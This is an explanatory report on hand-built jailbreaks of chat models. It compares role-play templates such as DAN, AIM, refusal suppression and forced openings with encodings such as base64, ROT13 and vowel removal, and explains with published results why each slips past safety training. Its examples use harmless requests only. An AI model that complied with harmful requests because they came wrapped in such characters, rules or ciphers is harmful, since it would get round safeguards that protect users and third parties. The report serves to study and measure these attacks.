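# Hand-Crafted Jailbreaks: Role-Play Templates Compared with Input Encodings

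## Safety-trained chat models and the two ways to build a jailbreak by hand

A jailbreak is a prompt altered to get a chat model to give an on-topic answer to a request its developers trained it to refuse. ChatGPT users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after its release, and people have since used them on other companies' models. Some jailbreaks come from programs that search for effective wording, but those written by hand mostly use one of two methods. The first leaves the request as it is and adds text around it, for instance by asking the model to answer as a character in a story. The second changes the request itself, for instance by putting it into Morse code or deleting its vowels, and relies on the model to work out the meaning.

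### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to help, and it may follow a question with more questions. Developers then fine-tune it on sample requests paired with good replies, which teaches it to follow instructions. Preference training often follows. People or other models compare replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) names the two usual methods for this step. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict the comparisons and scores the chat model's replies. Direct preference optimization trains the chat model on the comparisons directly,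 without a scoring model.

Safety training is the part of this process that uses harmful requests and treats refusal as the preferred reply. The same network that writes recipes and code also produces the refusals, without a separate module. It refuses an unfamiliar kind of input only to the extent that the training generalizes to it.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) propose two hypotheses about why jailbreaks work, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The competing objectives hypothesis is based on how models are trained. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose method GPT-4 inherited, the training objective rewards preferred replies, but it also penalizes drifting from the original model and rewards doing well on pretraining text. Safety therefore trades off against fluent continuation even during safety training. The mismatched generalization hypothesis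 is based on pretraining drawing on far more varied text than safety training does, so that a model picks up abilities that no refusal example covers.

Companies often also add filters around the model, such as a guard model, which is a separate classifier that screens the chat model's inputs or outputs. Someone using the finished product may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the chat model or from a filter.

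### What a chat window allows

Wei and colleagues assume an attacker who can type anything into a chat window, read the reply and try another version. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or training data, edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation), or rewrite earlier messages.

A user at a chat window controls only the text of the message and any processing of the reply afterwards, which rules out attacks that need other kinds of access. Programmers who use a model through its API can often set the system prompt. Wei and colleagues tried one hostile system prompt on the GPT models for comparison, but noted that it fell outside their assumptions. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an attack that leaves the question unchanged and alters the settings that control how the model picks its words. *Jailbreak Attacks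 and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that retrain the model on harmful examples.

### Two constructions, four cases

Call the original request P. A template is fixed text placed around P, so that the user sends

a + P + b

where a is the text before the request, b is the text after it, and either may be empty. The same a and b serve for any P. People who collect jailbreaks already store them this way: according to *JailbreakLens* (2024), most collections separate the question from the template and leave a placeholder where the question goes. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) calls the replaceable part the payload, and allows for templates that have none, such as a general demand to comply with whatever comes next. A demand of that sort fits the formula too, with a sent one message earlier than P.

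A function is a rule f that transforms the request before the user sends it, or a rule g that transforms the reply R after it comes back. The user sends

a + f(P) + b

and reads g(R). The rule f need not be reversible. ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, can be undone exactly, whereas a reader of text without vowels has to guess. If the reply comes back in ordinary language, g does nothing.

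The second formula also contains a and b, which makes functions harder to distinguish from templates. Most functions need a line of explanation, such as a note that the text below is in ROT13, but it would be odd to call that note a template. We can tell a pure function from a hybrid by replacing f(P) with the plain request P and removing the instructions for decoding and encoding. The jailbreak was a pure function if only P remains, and a hybrid if a character, a set of rules or a dictated opening remains as well.

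Two yes-or-no questions therefore give four cases. The first is whether a rule transforms the request or the reply, and the second is whether any text around the request does more than explain that rule. Here is an example of each case with a harmless request.

| Case | Message sent | How the user reads the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | How do I boil an egg? | As it stands |
| Pure template | You are a ship's cook writing to your nephew. How do I boil an egg? Stay in character. | As it stands |
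| Pure function | This question is in ROT13; reply in ROT13. Ubj qb V obvy na rtt? | Through the ROT13 decoder |
| Hybrid | You are a ship's cook writing to your nephew. This question is in ROT13; reply in ROT13. Ubj qb V obvy na rtt? Stay in character. | Through the ROT13 decoder |

These examples are structured like jailbreaks but aren't jailbreaks, because no model refuses to discuss eggs. Wei and colleagues tested real counterparts of every row. They sent each harmful request unchanged as a control, inside role-play templates, in base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits) with and without an accompanying instruction, and in base64 combined with rules against refusing and a forced opening.

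### Hard cases

Translation changes P, so by the formula it is a function, with f the translation out of English and g the translation back. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used Google Translate to put 440 requests into five languages, then translated the replies back into English before scoring them. But anyone who knows the language can read a translation as ordinary text, and no fixed table of symbols produces it. Xie and colleagues put languages in a separate group, whereas Chu and colleagues group Zulu with base64. Translation is best treated as a borderline function, and any average that includes it needs a note saying so.

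A request for encoded output, such as "How do I boil an egg? Reply in base64", counts as a function because the user needs a decoder to read the reply, even though the prompt is just fixed text next to a readable request. Wei and colleagues tested this version separately to find out how much of base64's effect came from the output. An instruction to reply in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data, counts as a template because a person can read the result directly.

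Splitting a word into pieces ("How do I boil an e + g + g?") alters the request and leaves the model to reassemble the word. The splitting is a function applied to the request, and the instruction to join the pieces is part of the decoding. Papers classify this technique differently. Yi and colleagues class splitting and reassembly as a kind of cipher, but their example of program code that joins the strings appears under templates. *JailBound* (2026) treats fragmentation as its own category.

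Requests rewritten by another model fit the scheme least well. For the role-play prompts in *SORRY-Bench*, Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 some examples and had it paraphrase each of the 440 requests in a role-play style, rather than inserting the requests into a template with a stock character. The original wording may not survive, so there is no fixed a or b, and f is whatever GPT-4 wrote. These prompts resemble templates in being readable and using a fictional frame, but their scores partly depend on GPT-4's paraphrasing. Wei and colleagues also asked the model under attack to invent its own disguise for a request. The disguised text is a transformation of P, but nobody could have written down the rule beforehand.

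Two other things share the name or the form of a template. One is the chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Developers use it during fine-tuning, and in a chat product the company's software normally inserts the markers. The model has to follow this format but the user does not, and *ChatBug* presents attacks that exploit this weakness. When Xie and colleagues left the markers out, Llama-2 and Gemma answered between 7 and 30 percentage points more of the harmful requests. But the chat template has nothing to do with role play, and a person limited to a chat window usually cannot remove it.

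Some suffixes are found by automated search. A program tunes a string, often meaningless to a human reader, until a model complies. Such a suffix fits a + P + b, with a empty, and anyone can paste it into a chat window once it exists. This report leaves these suffixes out because a person did not compose them and usually could not have. Yi and colleagues classify the best-known kind as a white-box attack, which needs access to a model's internals, although the resulting strings can also work on models whose internals are secret.

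### What studies call them

"Template-based" and "function-based" describe how someone assembled a prompt, not established schools of attack, and "template-based" already has several meanings in print. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses it for style constraints, personas and structured formats, which is close to the sense here. *SoK* (2026) uses it for taking complete ready-made prompts and generating many variants by controlled mutation, and puts most hand-written manipulation under "strategy-based". *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) uses the term broadly enough to include encryption.

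Other studies make a similar distinction under different names. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides 28 jailbreaks into 19 that use ciphers and 9 that do not. Its cipher jailbreaks encode the question and then embed the result in a template, so some of them may be hybrids under the test above, depending on what the surrounding text does.

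| Study | Nearest name for templates | Nearest name for functions | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization | These are proposed causes; requests for unusual formats such as JSON come under the second name |
| Zhu and colleagues | Non-cipher | Cipher | Non-cipher includes automated suffixes |
| Xie and colleagues | Writing styles | Encoding and encryption | GPT-4 rewrote the requests for each style; misspelling counts as a style |
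| Chu and colleagues | Human-based | Obfuscation-based | Obfuscation includes translation, synonyms and a base64 hybrid |
| Yi and colleagues | Template completion | Prompt rewriting | Rewriting includes automated genetic search |
| Giarrusso and colleagues | Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Encoding and obfuscation | Claims of administrator status form another family |
| *JailBound* | Scenario nesting | Obfuscation and encryption | Hybrids have their own category |

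Chu and colleagues record whether an attack modifies the original question, a distinction that is easy to confuse with the one between a function and a template. They count added text as modification, so they mark role-play prompts as modifying the question. The only attack on their list that leaves the question unmodified changes the sampling settings instead.

### Attack success rate

Nearly every comparison of jailbreaks relies on the attack success rate. Chu and colleagues define it as n/m, where m is the number of harmful requests tried and n is the number that succeeded. With their set of 160 questions, 40 successes would give a rate of 0.25. The difficulty lies in deciding which attempts count as successes.

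Wei and colleagues sorted replies by hand into three groups: the model refused, the model gave a harmful answer on the topic of P, or the outcome was unclear. Unclear replies matter most for functions. Suppose a model misreads the ROT13 question about eggs and returns nonsense, or a paragraph about boiling a leg of lamb. It has not refused, so there is no sign that safety training worked, but it has not answered the question either. The reply is evidence about how well the model reads ROT13, not about what it would have done had it understood.

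Other scoring rules put such replies into one of two categories. Xie and colleagues count a reply as fulfilling the request only if it has substantial content that directly helps with it, and count everything else, including nonsense, as refusal. They try to keep nonsense rare by wrapping encoded requests in a prompt with worked examples of the code, and they decode the replies before judging them. They also tested a cruder rule that counts any reply without phrases such as "I'm sorry" as compliance, so the same nonsense counts as a success. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human labels and 0 is chance, this rule scored 0.37, compared with 0.81 for a small model that they had fine-tuned as a judge.

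In a hypothetical test, a model receives 100 harmful requests in a cipher, answers 10, refuses 30 and garbles 60. The attack success rate is 10 percent. A two-way score would count the garbled replies as refusals, putting the refusal rate at 90 percent and making the model look very safe. Yet excluding the garbled replies, the model answered a quarter of the remaining 40 requests. A stronger model that could read the cipher might refuse or answer the other 60, and the 10 percent success rate can't be used to predict which.

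The rate also has to be compared with a baseline, because some models answer part of a "forbidden" list with no jailbreak. Without one, Llama 3 answered 39 percent of the questions that Chu and colleagues put to it. The rate depends on the number of attempts as well. In *JailbreakRadar*, the attack on sampling settings got 50 responses per question and counted as successful if any one of them succeeded, while the fixed templates and encodings got a single response. If each try had an independent 5 percent chance of working, at least one of 50 tries would work about 92 percent of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions rest on comparing rates that do not measure the same thing.

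## Templates: role play, refusal suppression and forced openings

Since a template leaves the request as it is, any change in the model's reply must come from the surrounding text. That text may assign the model a character, forbid certain words, dictate the first line of the answer or restrict its style. Most of the popular prompts do several of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which ones affect the reply.

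### Characters and stories

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a prompt that spread among ChatGPT users from late 2022. The user asks the model to play a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions and gives long instructions for the role. AIM, popular in 2023, adds a story in which Machiavelli has created an amoral adviser, and the model has to answer every question as that adviser.

DAN hardly has a personality, since the character is defined mainly by not refusing. Other prompts describe a person and leave the model to infer how that person would reply. In *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023) gave chatbots biographies of an invented mercenary, hacker, propagandist and scammer. They distinguish these prompts from DAN because DAN explicitly tells the model to ignore its constraints, while a biography only describes someone who would ignore them.

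A fiction frame doesn't have to include a villain. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four templates that each give a respectable reason for wanting the answer. The templates set the request in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a historical case study or a red-team exercise (a drill in which a friendly team plays the attacker).

### Rules about wording

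Refusal suppression restricts the wording of the model's response without assigning it a character. Wei and colleagues' version forbids apologies, disclaimers, negative remarks about the subject, and ordinary words that often appear in refusals, such as "unfortunately" and "unable". The rules appear both before and after the request, and they contain no reference to harm or instruction to comply.

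A short list of phrases can cover many refusals because refusals resemble one another. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Don't Say No* that refusals are more constrained and predictable than harmful answers, which vary with the question.

A forced opening specifies how the answer must begin. For the egg question from the previous section, the user might add "Start your reply with 'Absolutely! Here's how.'" DAN uses a mild form of this by requiring each reply to start with the character's name in brackets. Wei and colleagues also describe a variant that includes the refusal in the reply. The user asks for a lecture on content policy, followed by a set sentence that dismisses the lecture and turns to the request.

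Style rules work less directly. Chat models usually refuse in formal, professional language, so an instruction to use only short words excludes the usual phrasing without naming it.

### Competing objectives, step by step

According to the competing objectives hypothesis, these templates make the goals of following instructions and continuing text fluently conflict with safety. Those two goals act at different moments, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

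Suppose developers have trained a model to refuse questions about cooking, and a user asks how to boil an egg. The model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For simplicity, assume the reply begins with one of four words. "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" begin refusals, while "Place" (as in "Place the egg in cold water") and "Sure" begin answers.

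| First word of the reply | Plain request | With a rule against refusal words | With "Sure" as a forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Unfortunately | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Place | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Sure | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.81 |

The rule against refusal words divides the weight of "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" by 30. Probabilities must add up to 1, so "Place" and "Sure" become more likely even though the rule doesn't raise their weights. The forced opening multiplies the weight of "Sure" by 100. In both cases the model follows an instruction that looks harmless, and its training penalized it for refusing harmless instructions.

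Fluent continuation then takes over. Let A be the event that the reply opens like an answer and R the event that it opens like a refusal. Let c be the chance that an opening of type A leads to a full answer, and r the chance that a refusal turns into one. Then

P(answer) = P(A) × c + P(R) × r

Suppose a reply that starts with cooking instructions goes on to give the recipe with probability c = 0.95, since such text seldom breaks off to apologize, and a reply that starts with an apology does so with probability r = 0.02. The plain request then gets an answer 11 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent with the rule against refusal words and 78 percent with the forced opening. Both templates change the first word of the reply and leave c and r the same, because the model continues from that word as it learned to in pretraining.

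If this account is right, the wording of the instruction matters. An opening of "Hello!" should have little effect because a refusal can follow it as easily as an answer can, and Wei and colleagues did find it much weaker. But they could only test proprietary models from the outside, and they described their support for the hypothesis as indirect. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can read the probabilities directly.

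### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how Llama 2 and Gemma, two families of open-weight models, began their responses to 330 harmful requests. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

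Much of the models' safety depended on those few words. The researchers took the base models, which had been pretrained but not safety-trained, and inserted a refusal opening at the start of each reply. Without it, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6 percent of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4 percent. With "I apologize, but I cannot" in place, the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 percent. A model can therefore look safe even if training has taught it little more than how to begin its replies.

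Qi and colleagues checked whether real safety training had taken this shortcut by comparing each chat model with its base model, token by token, along a harmful answer written by another model. They measured the gap with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, this is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero when the distributions are the same. The gap was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after that. In the egg example's terms, safety training had lowered P(A) and barely changed c.

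One proposed explanation for why forced openings work is that training includes few examples of a model starting a harmful answer and then stopping. People who write sample refusals do not write them that way. Preference training scores the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, there are hardly any half-finished harmful answers left to penalize.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also write the first tokens of its reply, a technique called prefilling. A chat user with a forced opening can only ask for those tokens. Prefilling in effect sets P(A) to 1, so the share of harmful replies that follow is an estimate of c. For the Llama 2 chat model, that share was 42.1 percent after five tokens of a harmful answer and 57.0 percent after forty. Both figures are far below the invented 0.95, so the model often recovered from a harmful opening. Without the prefilled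 tokens, though, it had answered almost none of the same requests.

Further training made the model far more likely to recover from a harmful opening. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, and mixed in ordinary requests so that it would remain useful. The rate of harmful replies fell to 2.8 percent with five prefilled tokens and 4.5 percent with forty.

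Later papers mostly accept the finding and try to explain or repair it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to gradients (the signals that adjust a model's weights during training) that weaken at later positions in the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a theorem that, under its assumptions, both fine-tuning on sample replies and direct preference optimization change the model mainly near the start of its reply.

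This pattern is avoidable. The training method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization did between the 20th and 100th tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallow, but presents one that assesses the conversation before committing to an answer. In that model, the effect of training is spread across the assessment rather than concentrated in the opening words.

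"Shallow" also describes the model's output better than its internal states. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers interrupted harmful answers partway through and reinserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's internal states at that marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew clearer the longer the answer had run. This information had little effect on the next tokens the model produced.

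An account based on openings does not fully explain role play. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports tests on models that do not use the transformer, the standard design for chat models. An intervention made these models begin with a refusal, but when a prompt had them play a character, the role led the reply back toward a harmful answer. In the egg example, that would mean a higher r, which forced openings do not change.

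### Does role play need its own explanation?

One proposal is that a role-play prompt replaces the character whose words the model is predicting. In the underlying theory, set out by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model learns during pretraining to predict what many kinds of people and fictional characters would write. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and makes it the default. If refusing is one of the Assistant's traits, a prompt to play a hacker replaces the Assistant with a character who lacks that trait. The model need not weigh safety against anything, because it is predicting a character who would answer. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the theory is.

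Alternatively, role-play prompts may be ordinary competing-objectives attacks with a character added. Wei and colleagues explain DAN this way, as dense instructions plus a prescribed opening for the response, with the character mainly giving the model a reason to follow them.

Forced openings cannot distinguish between the two accounts, since both predict that they work. Marks and colleagues would say that a reply beginning "Sure" is evidence that this Assistant is complying, so the model continues to comply. A better test varies either the character or the instructions and keeps the other the same.

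Collu and colleagues ran something close to the first kind of test. They put 40 forbidden questions to two models under several conditions, including some in which the character had only a name. "James Smith" came from a request for common names, while "Marcus Blackwood" and "Dr. Cynthia Harrington" were names that models had given to villains they invented. The table shows how many questions got a harmful answer, with or without a disclaimer.

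| Character | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| James Smith | 5 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Marcus Blackwood | 27 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Dr. Cynthia Harrington | 4 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Full biography | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The instructions can't easily explain the jump from James Smith to Marcus Blackwood on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because only the name changed. Gemini answered 14 questions even as James Smith, so simply replacing the default assistant persona seems to have helped there. The last row is weaker evidence because the biographies came with a longer conversation and each specialist faced only the ten questions in its own field.

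In the same experiments, notorious real people such as Hitler and Pablo Escobar did not work as characters, and the models tended to drop the role when a request was explicitly harmful. In later automated tests, the biographies succeeded on 39 of 40 questions with GPT-4o mini and all 40 with GPT-4.1 mini, though a question counted as a success if any one of its 20 tries worked.

The largest early figures come from persona modulation, in which a prompt steers the model into a personality likely to go along with a particular kind of harm. In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation* (2023), Shah, Feuillade–Montixi and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the personalities and write the prompts, so these were not hand-crafted. The prompts covered 43 categories of harm, and each model gave 45 replies per category.

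| Model | Harmful replies without a persona | Harmful replies with a persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23% | 42.48% |
| Claude 2 | 1.40% | 61.03% |
| Vicuna-33B | 0.23% | 35.92% |

The classifier that scored the replies missed about a third of the harmful ones, so the true rates were probably higher. However, many of the requests were innocuous as written. One asked the model to describe the roles of men and women in society, which a chat model can answer harmlessly without any persona. The harm came from the character's opinions. Consistent with this, the method did best on xenophobia (96.3 percent across the three models), disinformation (83.0 percent) and sexism (80.7 percent). The contrast with the baseline is therefore good evidence that a character's values shape what the model writes, but weaker evidence that a character gets the model to give instructions it would otherwise withhold.

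Persona modulation may also have become less effective. Collu and colleagues tried to reproduce it and failed because the model kept flagging the prompts as violations of usage policy. Shah and colleagues estimated that writing a successful persona prompt without a model's help takes between one and four hours.

The case for instructions rests mainly on an experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues. They split each of their four templates into three parts: a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and a closing block with the task, the rules and the output format. They tested all eight combinations on four open-weight models. Without a persona, adding the closing block to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, and adding the scenario to the closing block raised it by 38.4 points. Adding a persona to both raised it by 12.4 points.

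So a template can have most of its effect without a character. The 12.4 points may understate what a persona can do, though, because the persona was added last, when the other parts had already raised the rate and left less room for it to rise. The personas also came from professional settings such as intelligence analysis, so the experiment did not test whether a model playing an immoral character adopts that character's morals.

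AIM and Evil Confidant, two prompts from the sharing site jailbreakchat.com, both assign the model an immoral character. When Wei and colleagues sent them to GPT-4 as ordinary messages, AIM got harmful answers to 75 percent of requests and Evil Confidant got none, which suggests that an immoral character is not enough to jailbreak the model. Evil Confidant reached 53 percent when used as a system prompt. Studies that place personas in the system prompt, as Shah and colleagues did for GPT-4 and Vicuna, may therefore overstate how well the same text would work in a chat window.

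Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, tested whether the position of a character description affects how often the model refuses. They tried 35 descriptions on GPT-4o mini. The lowest refusal rate for any description was 47.5 percent in the system prompt, 62.7 percent at the start of the user's message and 84.8 percent at the end.

Over 40 rounds, a program had language models merge and rewrite the descriptions, and kept the versions that drew the fewest refusals. Zhang and colleagues report that the evolved prompts cut refusals by 50 to 70 percent across several models. On GPT-4o mini, the model the search was run on, the refusal rate for one set of requests fell from 98.7 to 1.3 percent.

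The rate of harmful answers to those requests barely changed, rising from 4.8 to 5.0 percent. The model had stopped saying no but still did not help, and often changed the subject with a joke. It did this because the search had turned the winning prompts from characters in novels and films into something closer to style rules. Only one of the original 35 prompts asked for short sentences, compared with 29 of the final 35 for GPT-4o mini. Many also asked for rhetorical questions and self-deprecating humor. This seems to work like the short-words rule, in that "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" does not fit a whimsical voice, so the model declined in a whimsical way instead.

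Removing the stock refusal did help other attacks. When Zhang and colleagues combined the evolved prompt with requests that GPT-4o had reworded to be persuasive, the share of harmful answers rose to 68.1 percent, from 48.1 percent with the rewording alone.

A character description returned when Zhang and colleagues ran a second search on GPT-4o mini, selecting prompts for harmful answers instead of for missing refusals. The winning prompt described a charming manipulator with a thirst for power. On a different set of requests, it drew harmful answers to 45.1 percent, compared with 28.8 percent for the whimsical prompt and 22.5 percent with no persona. This supports the view that a character's values matter, although the manipulator prompt too included instructions to use short sentences and rhetorical questions. Studies of model activations also give this view some support. *The Assistant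 Axis* (2026) found that persona prompts moved a model away from its default character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that they activated an "evil" representation in a model that researchers had fine-tuned to be evil.

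## Functions: encodings, ciphers and vowel removal

A function that rewrites the request works only if the model can recover the meaning, and some transformations make that much harder than others.

### One question in six forms

The table shows a harmless question, "What time is it in Paris?", after six common transformations.

| Form | Result |
|---|---|
| Base64 | V2hhdCB0aW1lIGlzIGl0IGluIFBhcmlzPw== |
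| ROT13 | Jung gvzr vf vg va Cnevf? |
| Vowel removal | Wht tm s t n Prs? |
| Leetspeak | Wh@t t!m3 !s !t !n P@r!s? |
| Morse code | .-- .... .- - / - .. -- . / .. ... / .. - / .. -. / .--. .- .-. .. ... ..--.. |
| Word splitting | What ti + me is it in Par + is? |

Base64 works on bytes, the eight-bit units in which computers store text. It takes three bytes at a time, which makes 24 bits, and cuts them into four groups of six. Six bits can take 64 values, and each value has its own character. The word "Cat" goes through these stages:

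- Three bytes: 01000011 01100001 01110100
- Four groups of six bits: 010000 110110 000101 110100
- The same groups as numbers: 16, 54, 5, 52
- The characters for those numbers: Q2F0

Base64 encoding lengthens text by about a third because it turns every three bytes into four characters. Wei and colleagues incorrectly describe it as turning each byte into three characters, which would triple the length.

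ROT13 shifts each letter thirteen places, turning "Hello" into "Uryyb". Because thirteen is half the alphabet, applying it again restores the original. Vowel removal deletes only a, e, i, o and u. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits and symbols that look like them. Morse code writes every letter as a group of dots and dashes. Word splitting usually affects only the sensitive words.

### How the forms differ

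| | Base64 | ROT13 | Vowel removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a decoder recover the original exactly? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How does the text break into tokens? | Pieces that ignore word boundaries | Pieces of unfamiliar words | Pieces of words, some of them familiar abbreviations |
| How often does it occur in pretraining data? | Often, but much of it isn't English text | More often than any other letter shift | Probably seldom as whole sentences |
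| What did Wei and colleagues transform? | Request and reply | Request only | Request only |

*Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) defines a transformation f as invertible if there is an inverse f⁻¹ such that f⁻¹(f(s)) = s for every text s, apart from details such as capital letters. Base64, ROT13 and Morse code meet this definition, though Morse code needs the allowance for capitals. Vowel removal does not, because different texts can give the same result. "Tm" could be "time", "team", "item" or "atom". "What team is it in Paris?" and "What time is it in Paris?" become the same string, so no decoder could determine which one the user typed.

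A reader can still make a good guess. Given a transformed text y, the best guess is the original x with the highest value of

P(x) × P(y | x)

where P(x) is how likely someone is to write x in the first place, and P(y | x) is how likely the rule is to turn x into y. For vowel removal, P(y | x) is 1 for both questions about Paris, so P(x) decides between them. People ask about the time more often than about an unnamed team. Language models learn in pretraining which text is likely, so they should be good at this kind of guess.

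Only one original fits a ROT13 text, but P(x) still affects decoding when a model has only partly learned the rule. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that GPT-4 correctly decoded 51 percent of likely sentences from ROT13 and 13 percent of unlikely ones. It changed "owl" to "own" when decoding "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" A model that misreads a harmful request in this way may answer a different question.

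The way text breaks into tokens also affects how easily a model reads it. Developers build a model's vocabulary of tokens from strings that are frequent in ordinary text, so a common English word often has its own token. A rare string like "Gvzr", which is ROT13 for "Time", usually reaches the model in pieces that don't match single letters, although the cipher works letter by letter. ROT13 does encode a word the same way wherever it appears, whereas in base64 the encoding depends on the word's position. For example, "Cat" alone is Q2F0, but "A Cat" is QSBDYXQ=.

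Vowel removal loses information, but it keeps every consonant, the spaces, the punctuation and the word order, so the text still looks like badly typed English. Base64 preserves all the information in a form that doesn't resemble English.

A model can learn an encoding only if its pretraining data contains enough of it. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes screening the training files for StarCoder 2, an open model for writing code, for base64 strings of 64 characters or more. The filter suggests that such strings are common in code files. Many of them hold images or keys, though, so a model may see a lot of base64 but relatively little English text encoded in it.

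Letter shifts show the effect of frequency more clearly, because all 25 are about equally difficult. In C4, a large collection of web text, the three most common are shifts of 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. *Embers of Autoregression* reports accuracy below 3 percent for every shift outside the common three. GPT-4 probably did better on the common shifts because it had seen far more examples of them.

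A model can partly make up for a lack of examples by working through the steps. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), GPT-4's accuracy rose from zero on most shifts to an average of 32 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, and became nearly perfect when the reasoning converted letters to numbers. A model's ability to read a cipher therefore depends on how much work it does before answering.

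A user can also ask the model to encode its reply. In the base64 tests by Wei and colleagues, encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, and doing both worked far better than either alone. They suggest that encoding the reply helps because the first part of a reply influences whether the model refuses, as it does with forced openings. Training that made "Sorry" a likely first word in English may have done little to make its base64 form, U29ycnk=, a likely first string.

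### Mismatched generalization, step by step

Base64 is the clearest example of mismatched generalization. A model learns the encoding incidentally in pretraining, and the ability to follow instructions that it gains in fine-tuning carries over to instructions in base64. Refusal carries over less well, and safety training probably includes no harmful requests in base64. The model then answers a harmful request in base64 because nothing triggers a refusal. Under competing objectives, by contrast, the tendency to refuse is active but other goals outweigh it.

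An encoded request can bypass a model's safety training only if the model can read the encoding and the training did not cover it.

The hypothesis depends on refusal carrying over to encoded requests less well than instruction following does. That would make sense if refusal depends partly on how a request looks, because a model that responded only to meaning would refuse a harmful request in any form it could read. Vowel removal may therefore be a weaker jailbreak than base64 on a model that reads both, because a request without vowels still resembles the English requests in the safety training data.

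The two conditions lead to a prediction about how success changes as models improve. Let d be the chance that a model decodes a harmful request correctly, and s the chance that it refuses the request once it has decoded it. Then

success rate = d × (1 − s)

Here are three models with invented values.

| Model | d | s | Answered | Refused | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 2% | 90% |
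| Strong | 0.90 | 0.20 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Strong, with wider safety training | 1.00 | 0.95 | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Encoded jailbreaks rarely succeed against a weak model because it can't decode them. They succeed more often once a model can, and less often again if safety training extends to encoded text. Success rates are similar in the first and last cases, but the weak model is protected only by its inability to read the prompt, and that protection disappears as models improve.

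The formula doesn't require s to rise with d. Wei and colleagues therefore argue that scale alone won't fix the problem and may make it worse. GPT-4 could follow instructions in base64, which GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but it did so with fewer safeguards than in plain English. GPT-4 was still unreliable at ROT13, and they expected that a successor might manage it. They concluded that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode base64 can't detect a harmful request written in it.

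### Early tests with ciphers and languages

The best-known early study of ciphers is *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), which presents CipherChat, a framework for holding a whole conversation in code. The researchers used it to send models harmful requests in several ciphers and decoded the replies. They first checked by hand how many replies were valid, meaning natural and relevant to the request. The table shows their results for requests about crime written in ASCII, which replaces each character with its standard computer code.

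| Model | Valid replies | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 chat, 70 billion parameters | 0% | Not scored |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 68.3% |
| Claude 2 | 96% | 0% |

These results match the predicted pattern well. Llama 2 couldn't use the code, GPT-4 could and was less safe than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Claude 2 could use it but gave no unsafe replies. However, the models came from different companies, so the table doesn't show how one model changed as its training improved. Yuan and colleagues also invented ciphers by mapping the alphabet at random. These failed even with more than ten examples in the prompt, which fits the idea that models of the time could read only letter ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data.

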